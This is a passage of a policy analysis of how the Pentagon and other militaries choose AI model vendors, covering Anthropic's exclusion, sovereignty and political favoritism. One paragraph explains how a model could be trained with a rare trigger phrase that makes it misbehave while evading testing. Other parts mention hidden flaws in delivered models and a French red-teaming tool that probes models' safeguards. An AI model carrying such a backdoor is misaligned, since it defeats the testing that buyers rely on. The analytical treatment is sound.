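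Technical safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests to compile files on thousands of Americans, can work without anyone reporting a breach. A vendor can operate the filter itself only if the model runs on a system the vendor can access. Under NSPM-11, a vendor could apparently keep a filter that the government has approved, but could not later tighten it on its own. It is less clear what happens if an approved filter blocks an urgent request, since the agency might see that as disabling part of the system.

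The clearest requirement in NSPM-11 is that vendors must not have an off switch for their models. This is sensible for a system that people depend on in combat, because a vendor, or a hacker who broke into the vendor, could otherwise shut it down during a fight. Anthropic already met this requirement because it had no access to its models once they were installed.

The government stopped defending its claim about shutdowns during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a new model before delivering it. This concern is harder to dismiss, because a model could behave well in every test and badly in a rare situation that no one tried. But any vendor could hide such a flaw, and Lin found no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss a deliberate one. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

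Anthropic therefore had less practical control over the Pentagon's use of its model than OpenAI says it has. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which wanted a stricter promise but could not enforce it, and signed with OpenAI, which accepted a broader promise and kept its own safeguards. This makes sense if the Pentagon mainly cared about who has the authority to decide, but not if it mainly worried that a vendor could interfere with an operation.

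A vendor can also exert leverage more slowly, by no longer supplying new models. The rule against disabling systems does not require a company to supply its next model, though Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might try to force companies to do so.

### Who should decide?

The case for the Pentagon starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate a defense secretary, cut the budget or change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority as writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. A supplier also lacks the classified information needed to judge an operation. And if eight vendors each set their own limits, staff would have to remember what each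 model may be used for, possibly under fire.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Even a limit that is never enforced can make a commander hesitate, because the commander doesn't know how the vendor will interpret it.

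These are good reasons for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but they don't show that it needed to threaten the company's other business. It could have ended its own contract and told its contractors not to use Claude on Pentagon work. The government argued that ordinary procurement rules would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that those rules already have ways to handle risky subcontractors and that the record contained no explanation of why they would fail.

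Anthropic's case is different for each of its two limits. On autonomous weapons, the company made a claim about reliability, and a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails. Armies accept a manufacturer's weight limit for an aircraft without thinking that the manufacturer has taken over command. Even a model that misidentified only one target in 200 would have caused about 65 wrong strikes among the 13,000 in the campaign against Iran.

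However, a claim about reliability can be tested, and it can go out of date as models improve. The two sides could have agreed that Claude would not direct weapons until it passed a specified test, run by the Pentagon, with a passing score they had both accepted in advance. That would have used the company's knowledge without giving it a permanent veto. The Pentagon might still have objected to a vendor having any say in the score.

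On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that the law has not kept up. Agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. Analysts could never have read all of it, which protected people in practice even where the law did not. A language model could combine the records into a profile of almost anyone. The company also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

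Knowing how a model works gives a company some authority on that last point, but not on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. The best defense of Anthropic's position is that any company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong, especially while the law is unsettled. That protects the company's choice but does little for the public, since the Pentagon can turn to a vendor that doesn't object. Only Congress can set a limit that applies to every vendor.

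## How do other countries choose?

The Pentagon can choose among several American developers. Most other defense ministries have no frontier developer at home, so they must decide how much to rely on a foreign one. They therefore weigh a developer's nationality alongside quality and price. Control of the weights also matters more to them, because a ministry with a working copy of a model can keep using it if the developer, or the developer's government, later objects.

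### France and Mistral

France has centered its choice on one domestic company, but it started with its own tool. In early 2025 the armed forces ministry (ministère des Armées, 2025) began giving all its staff GenIAl.intradef, an assistant on its internal network that answers questions, summarizes, translates and transcribes recordings. The ministry's engineers adapted the chat model to military vocabulary and tested it for several months. The announcement includes no test results and does not name the underlying model.

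The ministry then turned to Mistral, a Paris developer, signing a cooperation agreement in March 2025 and later a framework agreement, which sets terms for orders from many offices. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the framework agreement dates from December 16, 2025, lasts three years and has an undisclosed value. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reports that the armed services can use it, as can public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models (train them further for particular jobs) on defense data.

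The ministry's defense AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. Its position resembles CDAO's, but AMIAD also has engineers who develop AI themselves. The ministry has also ordered a classified supercomputer from Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise to process confidential data under national control. "Sovereign" here evidently means that France controls the machine once it is installed, not that French companies made all of it.

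The work already goes beyond office tasks. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotics unit called Pendragon.

France set out its criteria most clearly in June 2026, when the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defense AI an essential security interest. The ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) says the ministry needs fast purchasing, leading technology and trusted suppliers, and that ordinary procedures often fail to deliver all three at once. The declaration lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures under European law, which Vautrin said could shorten some purchases from months to weeks. The Pentagon uses other transaction agreements for much the same reason. But the French ministry defines defense AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing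 force, so an office assistant may not qualify for these procedures.

The meaning of that statement depends on the word "trusted", which the ministry does not define. If it means European, there is little to compare. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military* describes Mistral as the only EU company with competitive language models. France has not published a comparison of Mistral with American models on military tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much quality, if any, it gave up for independence.

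In April 2025 the French ministère des Armées gave a prize to PRISM Eval for a tool that attacks language models with many combinations of methods. AMIAD experts sat on the jury. According to the ministry's *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the tool checks whether a model can be made to produce dangerous content, leak sensitive information or bypass its safeguards. The ministry did not say that models must pass these tests before being bought.

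France is also trying to avoid dependence on its own arms makers. Its procurement agency is rewriting contract clauses to require open architectures that can incorporate AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

Preferring domestic suppliers can make it harder to win support from allies, who see those suppliers as foreign. Arcadia, a command system that involves Mistral, Thales and Safran, failed to win European funding in 2026. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project was judged too French, although about ten manufacturers from several countries had joined the bid.

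### Losing access to a foreign model

The French worry about foreign suppliers became concrete in mid-2026. Anthropic suspended all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on US government orders, according to *Dépendances numériques*, Theatrum Belli's summary of a French parliamentary inquiry. Economy minister Roland Lescure told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the order had even cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees. He predicted that it could backfire because it pushed companies everywhere to do without the model. At the inquiry, a member of the Assemblée nationale said that the "kill switch" was no longer just a hypothesis.

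Anthropic's usage policy had nothing to do with this. A buyer can agree with a vendor on every term and still lose the model because the vendor must obey its own government. A ministry that compares only usage policies will miss this risk, which is the strongest practical argument for making the vendor's home country a selection criterion.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the French army should not let Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse. Mensch would gain if France avoided his American rivals, and his argument is only partly convincing. If Mythos finds a flaw and a programmer fixes it, the flaw stays fixed even if France later loses the model. Dependence arises because new code must also be checked, but going without Mythos is dangerous too if attackers have a better model than the defenders. Sending military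 code to a foreign company also puts secrets at risk, which a ministry could avoid only by running the model on its own machines.

In 2025 Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian and two partner outlets had reported in August that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision on September 25 and said the company's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft based its decision on its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and left Israel's cybersecurity services in place.

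Microsoft could do this because it ran the services itself. Anthropic objected to a similar use but had no such power over the copies of Claude that the Pentagon had installed. Microsoft's action also had a limited effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the first story, about seven weeks before the announcement. Stored data can be moved in days if another cloud provider accepts it. Moving agents and workflows built around one company's model would probably take longer, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

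### Britain's rules for bought AI

Britain has a much more detailed public standard than France and applies it to foreign and domestic suppliers alike. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires the same confidence in AI that the ministry buys as in AI that it builds. *Defence* (Pollard, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, repeated this rule and added that the ministry would use outside testing firms.

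Several of the requirements bear directly on language models:

- Officials must define performance targets for the setting in which the AI will work, and show that it meets them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure.
- After an update, testers must check old behavior as well as new, in case the AI has become worse at something it used to do.
- If the AI comes from abroad, a designated senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.
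- If an AI system behaves unacceptably in service, staff must take it out of use until the appropriate level of management has reviewed it.

The ministry also advises officials to check whether foreign export controls could limit its freedom to operate, change or upgrade a system. It gave this advice about a year and a half before the American order on Mythos.

These rules are closer to a test of behavior than anything in Hegseth's January memo, but they suit a narrow system better than a general-purpose chatbot. A program that identifies ships in radar images operates under clearly defined conditions, so testers can sample those conditions. Staff may ask a chatbot about anything from pensions to minefields, so an official would have to approve it for specified tasks and find a way to keep people from using it for others.

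Another of the ministry's rules, taken literally, seems to exclude almost every leading model. It requires documentation of the origin of all training data, including its legal and ethical compliance. Frontier developers train on enormous collections of text and do not publish full inventories. Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this, because they do not contain a list of sources.

The ministry gives officials some discretion. A supplier whose product contains commercial software must give "compelling arguments" that the software has not undermined confidence in the whole product. A cover note also describes many of the requirements as an "ideal end state" and says teams that fall short should understand the risk and plan how to comply. That is realistic, but it means the existence of the requirements is weak evidence that any particular model has met them.

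Britain has also planned to compare suppliers' models directly. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, describes a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, against requirements such as JSP 936. The platform builds on an earlier Royal Navy project that tested several suppliers' models side by side. The center intended to open it by March 2026, and promising models would then undergo fuller tests before deployment.

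In principle, this is a better way to choose than the Pentagon's trial with 25 users, because every supplier faces the same tests and gets feedback. But the announcement doesn't mention language models, and no scores appear to be public. The platform may be more useful for image recognition, where each question has a known answer.

Everyday use gets less attention. In response to an information request, Britain's Ministry of Defence said it does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves staff to verify what AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). It is reasonable for users to check low-risk work themselves, but without records the ministry will struggle to learn which model makes the most mistakes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* concludes that none of Britain's measures yet amounts to a process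 that can deliver AI safely at the pace of operations. It recommends more testing capacity and contracts that secure data rights and continuity of service.

### A domestic layer over foreign models

Britain is spending some of its money on the software around the model. On December 2, 2026, the government announced a £3.1 million contract with the British company Arondite, whose Cobalt platform the Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) says the Ministry of Defence will be able to swap models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Under a separate £2 million contract, Doubleword will give government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months.

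This is a sensible form of independence for a country without a national champion like Mistral, but it doesn't guarantee an equally good replacement if an American model becomes unavailable.

NATO went further toward an American package, buying a version of Palantir's Maven for its operational command in March 2025. It said the purchase took only six months from stating the requirement. The announcement mentioned large language models but did not name their developers. Buying an integrator's product may leave the choice of model to a company in another country. It is not publicly known whether NATO's version ever used Claude, or whether it changed models when the Pentagon's did.

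In November 2025 NATO signed a separate contract with Google for an air-gapped cloud, which runs in the customer's own facility with no connection to the internet or to Google. BWI, the German military's IT company, had ordered a similar Google cloud in May, and Britain's defense ministry did so in September under a contract reportedly worth £400 million. An air gap prevents the vendor from reading data or switching a service off remotely, but the customer still needs the vendor for updates, spare parts and, usually, a license.

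The German contract shows that the government accepts American technology under those conditions, but it does not show which language models the armed forces use. Some models may come built into other products. Mistral announced an alliance with Helsing, a German defense company, in February 2025, so German forces could end up using a French model without signing a contract with Mistral.

South Korea could follow France's approach. In August 2025 its government chose five domestic teams to build national models with public support. That decision was industrial policy and does not show which model the South Korean military prefers.

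### What Chinese tenders show

Most of the public evidence on China comes from procurement tenders, which are invitations for companies to bid and often describe what the buyer wants. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen about a dozen People's Liberation Army tenders from that year that named DeepSeek, and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies publish the weights of leading models.

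These notices are good evidence of demand, because an office took the time to write each requirement and named DeepSeek in it. They are also consistent with a preference for domestic models, though Chinese units had little choice, since American developers don't offer services to them.

A tender doesn't show that anyone won the contract, that the system worked or that soldiers used it. It may be for a server that happens to come with DeepSeek installed, in which case the office is mainly buying hardware. Award notices are stronger evidence because they name a winner. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related award notices, but they were from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek became widely known.

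Tender counts can overstate use if offices cancel projects or abandon the software. They can understate it if units download the model without a purchase, or if secret units buy through channels that outsiders can't see. The twelve-to-one ratio is therefore poor evidence that the Chinese military considers DeepSeek better than Qwen. It may only show that officials had heard more about DeepSeek that year.

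### Running open weights

An agency that wants to run an open-weight model copies the files onto its own servers, installs software to run them, and connects its users and data. From then on the developer can't withdraw the model, because it has no connection to the agency's copy. If the license has conditions, the developer would have to learn of a breach and go to court to enforce them. A foreign government can block future versions, and perhaps the export of chips, but it can't easily reach files already on a ministry's disks.

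Control of the copy therefore matters more for continuity of service than the developer's nationality. A French ministry would be less likely to lose access to an American open model on its own machines than to a French model it could reach only through an American cloud.

An agency that runs a model with open weights takes over work that the vendor of a hosted product usually does. It has to build filters, watch for misuse, fix problems and decide when to replace the model. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing military questions, but that may weaken refusals the agency wants to keep.

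Hardware can force further changes. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes, and 200 gigabytes if engineers compress each one to half a byte. The compressed version is much cheaper to run, but it may behave differently, as Li and colleagues found with small models. The developer's published scores for the full model don't measure any such difference.

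Fine-tuning also multiplies the testing work. If a ministry adapts one model for six offices and replaces the underlying model twice a year, it has 12 versions to test each year. But its test results stay valid longer, because a model on its own servers doesn't change until someone changes it. Evaluators can also repeat a test as often as they like and study the model's internal workings, which a vendor that keeps its weights secret may not allow.

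Some flaws would probably survive all this testing. A developer, or an intruder, could train a model to behave badly only when a prompt contains a rare phrase. If the phrase appears in one of every 10 million ordinary prompts, a test with 100,000 such prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Nobody has a dependable way to find such a trigger by inspecting the weights. National origin therefore still matters, because a buyer that can't rule out sabotage by testing has to consider who made the model and who could have tampered with it. But trusting a domestic developer doesn't protect a buyer from ordinary mistakes, which a French or British model can make as easily as an American one.

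### The buyers compared

Other countries share some of the American approach. France and the United States both loosened purchasing rules to get AI faster, and France, Britain and the Pentagon all want systems in which they can replace the model. None of them has published scores comparing rival language models on military work. The buyers differ most in how they treat a model's country of origin and in who holds its weights. The table shows what is publicly known as of early December 2026.

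| Buyer | Domestic origin | Control of the weights | Number of vendors | Is behavior tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading suppliers are domestic; AI from China and three other countries barred, with waivers | Installed copies run without the vendor; open models being added | Eight companies for classified networks | Some trials; no comparative scores public |
| France | Central aim | Mistral's products run on French infrastructure | One main developer | Prize for a testing tool; no required test known |
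| Britain | Preferred for the software layer, not required for models | Open-weight service for government under contract | Designed for many | Required by JSP 936; no scores public |
| NATO | American integrator and cloud accepted | Not public | Model developers not named | Not public |
| Germany | American cloud accepted | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| China | Tenders name domestic models | Open weights allow units to run their own copies | At least two developers named | Tenders don't show it |
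| Israel | American cloud and AI services accepted | Microsoft ran the services it withdrew | Not public | Not public |

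## Does politics outweigh measured capability?

The Pentagon bars Chinese models, but nationality can't explain how it chooses among American ones. Officials may pick the models that perform best, the ones that already have security approval, the ones whose makers accept the government's terms, or the ones whose makers they like. Critics call both of the last two "politics", but a military buyer can have good reasons to insist on its terms, whereas a donation or a grudge is never a good reason to choose a model.

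Each explanation leads to different expectations:

- **Capability:** test results would come before decisions, and a company without a finished model would not get in.
- **Existing approval:** companies with accredited products would arrive first, whoever owned them.
- **Terms:** any company that refused would be out, however good its model, and could return if it changed its mind.
- **Favor:** a company's fortunes would follow its owners' relations with the administration, and critics would stay out even if they accepted the terms.

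### Anthropic's exclusion and the war with Iran

The Pentagon can't have dropped Anthropic over capability, since the trial of replacements that The Star described began only afterward. Officials also praised Claude's quality in private. During the dispute, one defense official said the talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

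The dispute over terms fits the timing much better, because the exclusion came right after Anthropic refused Hegseth's final demand. Michael's March 4 email, which included a new draft contract, also suggests that he would have taken the company back if it had signed. If he had been acting purely on dislike, he would have had no reason to send the draft.

But when a negotiation fails, the buyer normally just goes elsewhere, whereas Hegseth also tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called this "attempted corporate murder". OpenAI announced a deal within hours and said that it, too, ruled out mass domestic surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The Pentagon may have preferred OpenAI's looser wording, or it may have favored the company regardless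 of the terms.

Less than a day after OpenAI announced the deal, Trump said the United States had struck Iran. The military kept relying heavily on Claude, through Maven, for its operations there. The best explanation is that Claude was already approved for the classified networks and no other model was ready on them. Claude's quality may also have been a reason, since it had admirers in the department. The military's continued use of Claude is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was an urgent danger, although officials could have judged the risk tolerable for a few months.

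Existing approval explains less about what happened after the break. PYMNTS reports, citing people in the industry, that the Pentagon then cut the time for getting AI onto classified networks from 18 months or more to under three months. If that is right, slow approval was partly a choice, since the Pentagon could speed it up for companies it wanted. A company's approval may therefore be a result of its selection rather than the cause.

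### Why other agencies wanted Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model allows a more revealing comparison because the company and its politics stayed the same while the buyers differed. Anthropic thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to only about 40 organizations. Most of them used the model to look for security flaws in their own systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA had access.

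Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, but only one said that other parts of the Pentagon were using it more widely. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). Later reports described the NSA testing military networks with the model, so its use there is now better established, but the claim of wider use still depends on one anonymous source.

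Civilian agencies wanted Mythos as well. The Treasury and the Department of Energy help protect the financial system and the power grid, and the model could show them where banks and utilities were vulnerable. An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. The official said this was because limits on weapons don't matter to a department worried about Chinese attacks on the grid.

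This pattern fits agencies wanting the model when it was good at something they needed and the disputed limits didn't affect their work. If White House hostility had decided the matter, Anthropic would have been kept out everywhere, as Trump had ordered on February 27. But seven weeks later, his chief of staff and treasury secretary met Amodei to discuss the government's use of Mythos. Judge Lin's order in March had suspended the ban for civilian agencies, but it didn't require anyone to seek out the company.

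Pentagon leaders tried to treat Mythos as an exception. Michael called it "a separate national security moment", according to DW, while insisting that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. In May he predicted that rivals would match Mythos within months. If so, the Pentagon lost little by excluding Anthropic. But he was defending his own decision, and the NSA evidently didn't want to wait.

### xAI and its owner's changing fortunes

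In early 2025, Elon Musk was running the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, was investigating whether that role could give Musk's company xAI an advantage over competitors (Blumenthal, 2025). In June, Musk and Trump fell out publicly, and Trump threatened to end Musk's government contracts. On July 14, less than six weeks later, the Pentagon gave xAI an award worth up to $200 million. DefenseScoop mentioned the quarrel in its story on the award, *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

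xAI won its award in July 2025, after Musk had fallen out with Trump, which suggests that Trump's favor did not decide the choice. However, awards take months to prepare, and officials could have chosen the company while Musk was still in the government.

Relations with the Pentagon were plainly good by January 12, 2026, when Hegseth spoke alongside Musk at a SpaceX site in Texas. Hegseth announced that day that Grok would be available on the Pentagon's networks, including classified ones, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). In February, the Pentagon signed an agreement for classified use of Grok.

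The Pentagon reportedly gave Grok classified access despite warnings. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cites press reports that a classified NSA review had found security concerns with Grok that other models didn't have. The General Services Administration had reportedly raised concerns too. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI reportedly stepped down after circulating memos about Grok's safety that got little attention. If these reports are accurate, officials knew of an unfavorable evaluation and approved the model anyway.

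That is the best evidence that something other than test results decided xAI's case, but favoritism toward Musk is only one possible explanation. In February the Pentagon was trying to end its dependence on Claude, and xAI had accepted all lawful uses on classified systems before the break with Anthropic. A buyer who didn't favor Musk might have made the same deal to gain leverage. Favoritism also didn't get xAI onto GenAI.mil ahead of OpenAI, since Vincent reported that Grok and ChatGPT arrived on the same day.

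Grok 4.6 did well in the planning test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, which could be a good reason to keep using Grok. But that model came out long after the Pentagon had chosen the company that makes it.

### Reflection and the president's son

Reflection had not released a model when the Pentagon announced an agreement with the company on May 1. Its backers include 1789 Capital, a venture firm where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner and investor (The Express Tribune, 2026).

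The Pentagon said it wanted open models, and the Department of Energy made a similar choice three weeks later. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the department picked Reflection to supply models for research at its 17 national laboratories, although the company still had no public frontier model. The Energy Department's decision is not independent evidence of quality, because both departments answer to the same president, though they may also have seen the same technical promise.

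The Pentagon's desire for open models doesn't explain why it picked this company. Nvidia, another of the eight, had already released open models. Meta had too, and federal agencies could get its models through an arrangement with GSA, but Meta was not on the list. The Pentagon may not have asked Meta, or Meta may have declined.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion the connection justifies. Suppose five American companies could have supplied open models and the Pentagon chose two of them without regard to politics. Reflection's chance of selection would be 40%, compared with close to 100% if political favor decided the choice. Someone who put the probability of favor at 10% should therefore raise it to about 22%, and someone who started at 50% should raise it to about 71%. Reflection's lack of a model makes its chance under a neutral process lower than 40%, which would raise both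 figures. If the Pentagon saw private demonstrations of an early version, that would lower them.

Democratic lawmakers have asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate a broader pattern. Their letter, published in August by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), cites reports that $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans had gone to more than a dozen companies with ties to the president's sons. The total alone doesn't establish favoritism. An investigator would need to know how many similar companies without such ties applied and how many won.

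### Donations, jobs and shares

Nearly every vendor has given money to political causes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna made the largest recent gift from an AI executive, giving $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give directly to a candidate.) MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), so about a quarter came from the Brockmans. Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) reports that Sam Altman was among the other AI donors to the super PAC and Trump's inauguration fund.

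Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, according to federal election filings. Google, Amazon and Nvidia each gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor regulating AI.

These sums don't match the order in which the Pentagon adopted the companies' models. Google gave a tiny fraction of what Musk spent, yet Gemini reached GenAI.mil more than eight months before Grok. OpenAI won its first Pentagon award in June 2025, before the Brockmans' gift, but its classified agreement came five months after the gift. The donors also had other things to gain. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a campaign against tougher AI laws, and its success could be worth far more to OpenAI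 than a $200 million contract.

Anthropic is the only leading developer that the Pentagon has excluded. It made a large donation to the other side of the argument over regulation, but it is also the developer that refused the Pentagon's terms. With only one excluded company, the donation and the refusal explain the exclusion equally well. However, the dispute over terms began months before the donation, which favors the refusal as the explanation.

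Lobbying records are even less helpful. Companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying, which general subjects they lobby on and which agencies they contact, but not what they ask an official to do about a particular contract.

OpenAI also hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, says the job could raise concerns about conflicts of interest (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Driscoll joined after OpenAI had won its agreements, so he can't have used the job to help it win them. The risk is that officials will favor a company they hope to join, but no public evidence shows that Driscoll did.

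The most serious question about an official's finances concerns Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum behind its designation. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* (2026) reports, based on disclosures reviewed by the news outlet the Lever, that he had a multimillion-dollar stake in one of Anthropic's competitors. Before his confirmation, Warren (2025) had asked him to sell holdings that Pentagon contracts could affect and to stay out of matters involving his former employers and clients.

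Federal criminal law bars officials from working on a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Lawyers could argue over whether excluding one company has such an effect on a rival's shares. The stake gave Michael a possible motive, but it doesn't show he acted on it. He also had an obvious official motive, since he was carrying out Hegseth's order on lawful use. The dates of any sale, recusal or waiver would show how serious the conflict was.

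Other reported financial interests are smaller or further from the decisions. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock when the company went public in June 2026. The Army said he used an ordinary brokerage account (Levinthal, 2026, *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*). SpaceX has no Army contracts, and CDAO, not the Army, runs the portal that offers Grok. *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) questioned the AI investments of David Sacks, a White House adviser, but no public evidence shows that he picked the Pentagon's vendors.

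### Statements about ideology

Officials have openly attacked Anthropic's views. Michael accused Amodei of having a "God complex" and called him a liar (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). In May, Michael argued that the company's ideological stance might be incompatible with the Pentagon's mission. Axios reports that important officials regarded Anthropic's leaders as "woke doomsters" and that some relished imposing the designation. Some of the same officials thought Anthropic's tools were the best available for national security.

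In these arguments, some officials used "ideology" to mean Anthropic's general politics, while others meant its belief that a developer should limit military use. The second meaning restates the dispute over terms. Lazarus quotes Michael complaining about a company that would sell to the department but not let it "do Department of War things". That complaint would also apply to a conservative company with the same policy.

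One way to tell whether politics outweighs capability is to check whether officials hold every vendor to the same standard. Hegseth's January strategy forbids models with ideological tuning. On the day the Pentagon announced it, he welcomed Grok, which Defense One described as known for a partisan slant. If evaluators have tested Grok for objectivity, they have not published the results. Until they do, it is reasonable to suspect that officials apply the rule more strictly to some companies than to others.

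Michael has since told The Information that the government could use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). This suggests that he cares about control over vendors generally, not only about Anthropic's politics.

### What would prove improper influence

A message telling staff to choose or reject a company because of its donations, investors or public criticism would be direct proof of political influence. A selection record in which a senior official overruled the evaluators without a military reason would be strong evidence. So would contracts in which the Pentagon gave one company a term it denied to another, or figures showing that politically connected companies won far more often than equally qualified companies without connections.

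No public evidence about donations, investments or family ties meets any of these standards. The evidence of hostility to Anthropic's speech is much stronger, and it persuaded the California court but not the D.C. Circuit. The reported NSA review of Grok might show that an evaluation was overruled, but only if the review and the reasons for going ahead with Grok became public.

The Pentagon has a reasonable defense, because assured access is a real military requirement whatever the politics of Anthropic's executives. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael told a podcast the department had been shocked to realize how much it relied on Anthropic. This came after the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, when Anthropic asked Palantir about its model's use. A careful official could have decided then to seek firmer terms and more suppliers.

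The companies the Pentagon chose also don't form a political faction. It signed with both Musk's and Altman's companies, though the two men are bitter rivals who have fought in court. Google and Microsoft aren't generally known as allies of the president. Officials may also have classified test results that could justify some of the choices, such as keeping xAI or trusting Reflection, but such results couldn't explain Anthropic's exclusion.

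### How much each explanation accounts for

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence public in early December 2026. "Favor" includes hostility.

| Decision | Capability | Existing approval | Terms | Favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awards to four developers, July 2025 | Most, by reputation and not by published tests | Little | Little; Anthropic already had limits | Little |
| xAI admitted to classified networks, February 2026 | Unclear | Little | Much | Possible |
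| Pentagon stops buying from Anthropic, February 2026 | None | None | Most | Some |
| Designation and wider ban on Anthropic, February and March 2026 | None | None | Some | Some; the courts disagree |
| Claude kept in use against Iran, 2026 | Some | Most | None | None |
| Mythos at the NSA, April 2026 | Most | Unclear | Some | None |
| OpenAI and Google admitted to classified networks, 2026 | Some | Some | Most | Little evidence |
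| Reflection admitted, May 2026 | None shown | None | Some | Possible |

xAI and Reflection both accepted the Pentagon's terms and had connections to people in power, so they are the hardest cases for telling which of the two explains why a company was chosen. The most useful missing record is a list of companies that were willing to sign but were turned away. If it includes equally capable companies without connections, favoritism is the better explanation. If the list is empty, the Pentagon took every company that accepted its terms, and connections probably made no difference.

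## Do safety properties count in selection?

The way a company behaves in negotiations has clearly affected whether the Pentagon buys from it. It is less clear whether its model's behavioral safety, meaning how reliably the model acts as its operators intend, has any effect. Officials routinely say that safety matters to them, but a decision that came out differently because of a model's behavior would be much better evidence. Any of these would qualify:

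- a published gate, such as a maximum rate of unauthorized actions in a test
- a weight for behavior in the scoring of rival models
- a rejection or delay because a model behaved badly
- a restriction on a model's use after a failure

### Gates

Until June 2026, a published Biden-era framework governed the use of AI in US national security. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) explains that the framework banned certain uses, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. It governed what agencies did with AI more than how a model behaved, so it was only a partial safety requirement for selecting models. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden-era policy, and EPIC objects that the memorandum contains no comparable framework. Trump also ordered a new policy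 for governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, so a replacement may exist that isn't public.

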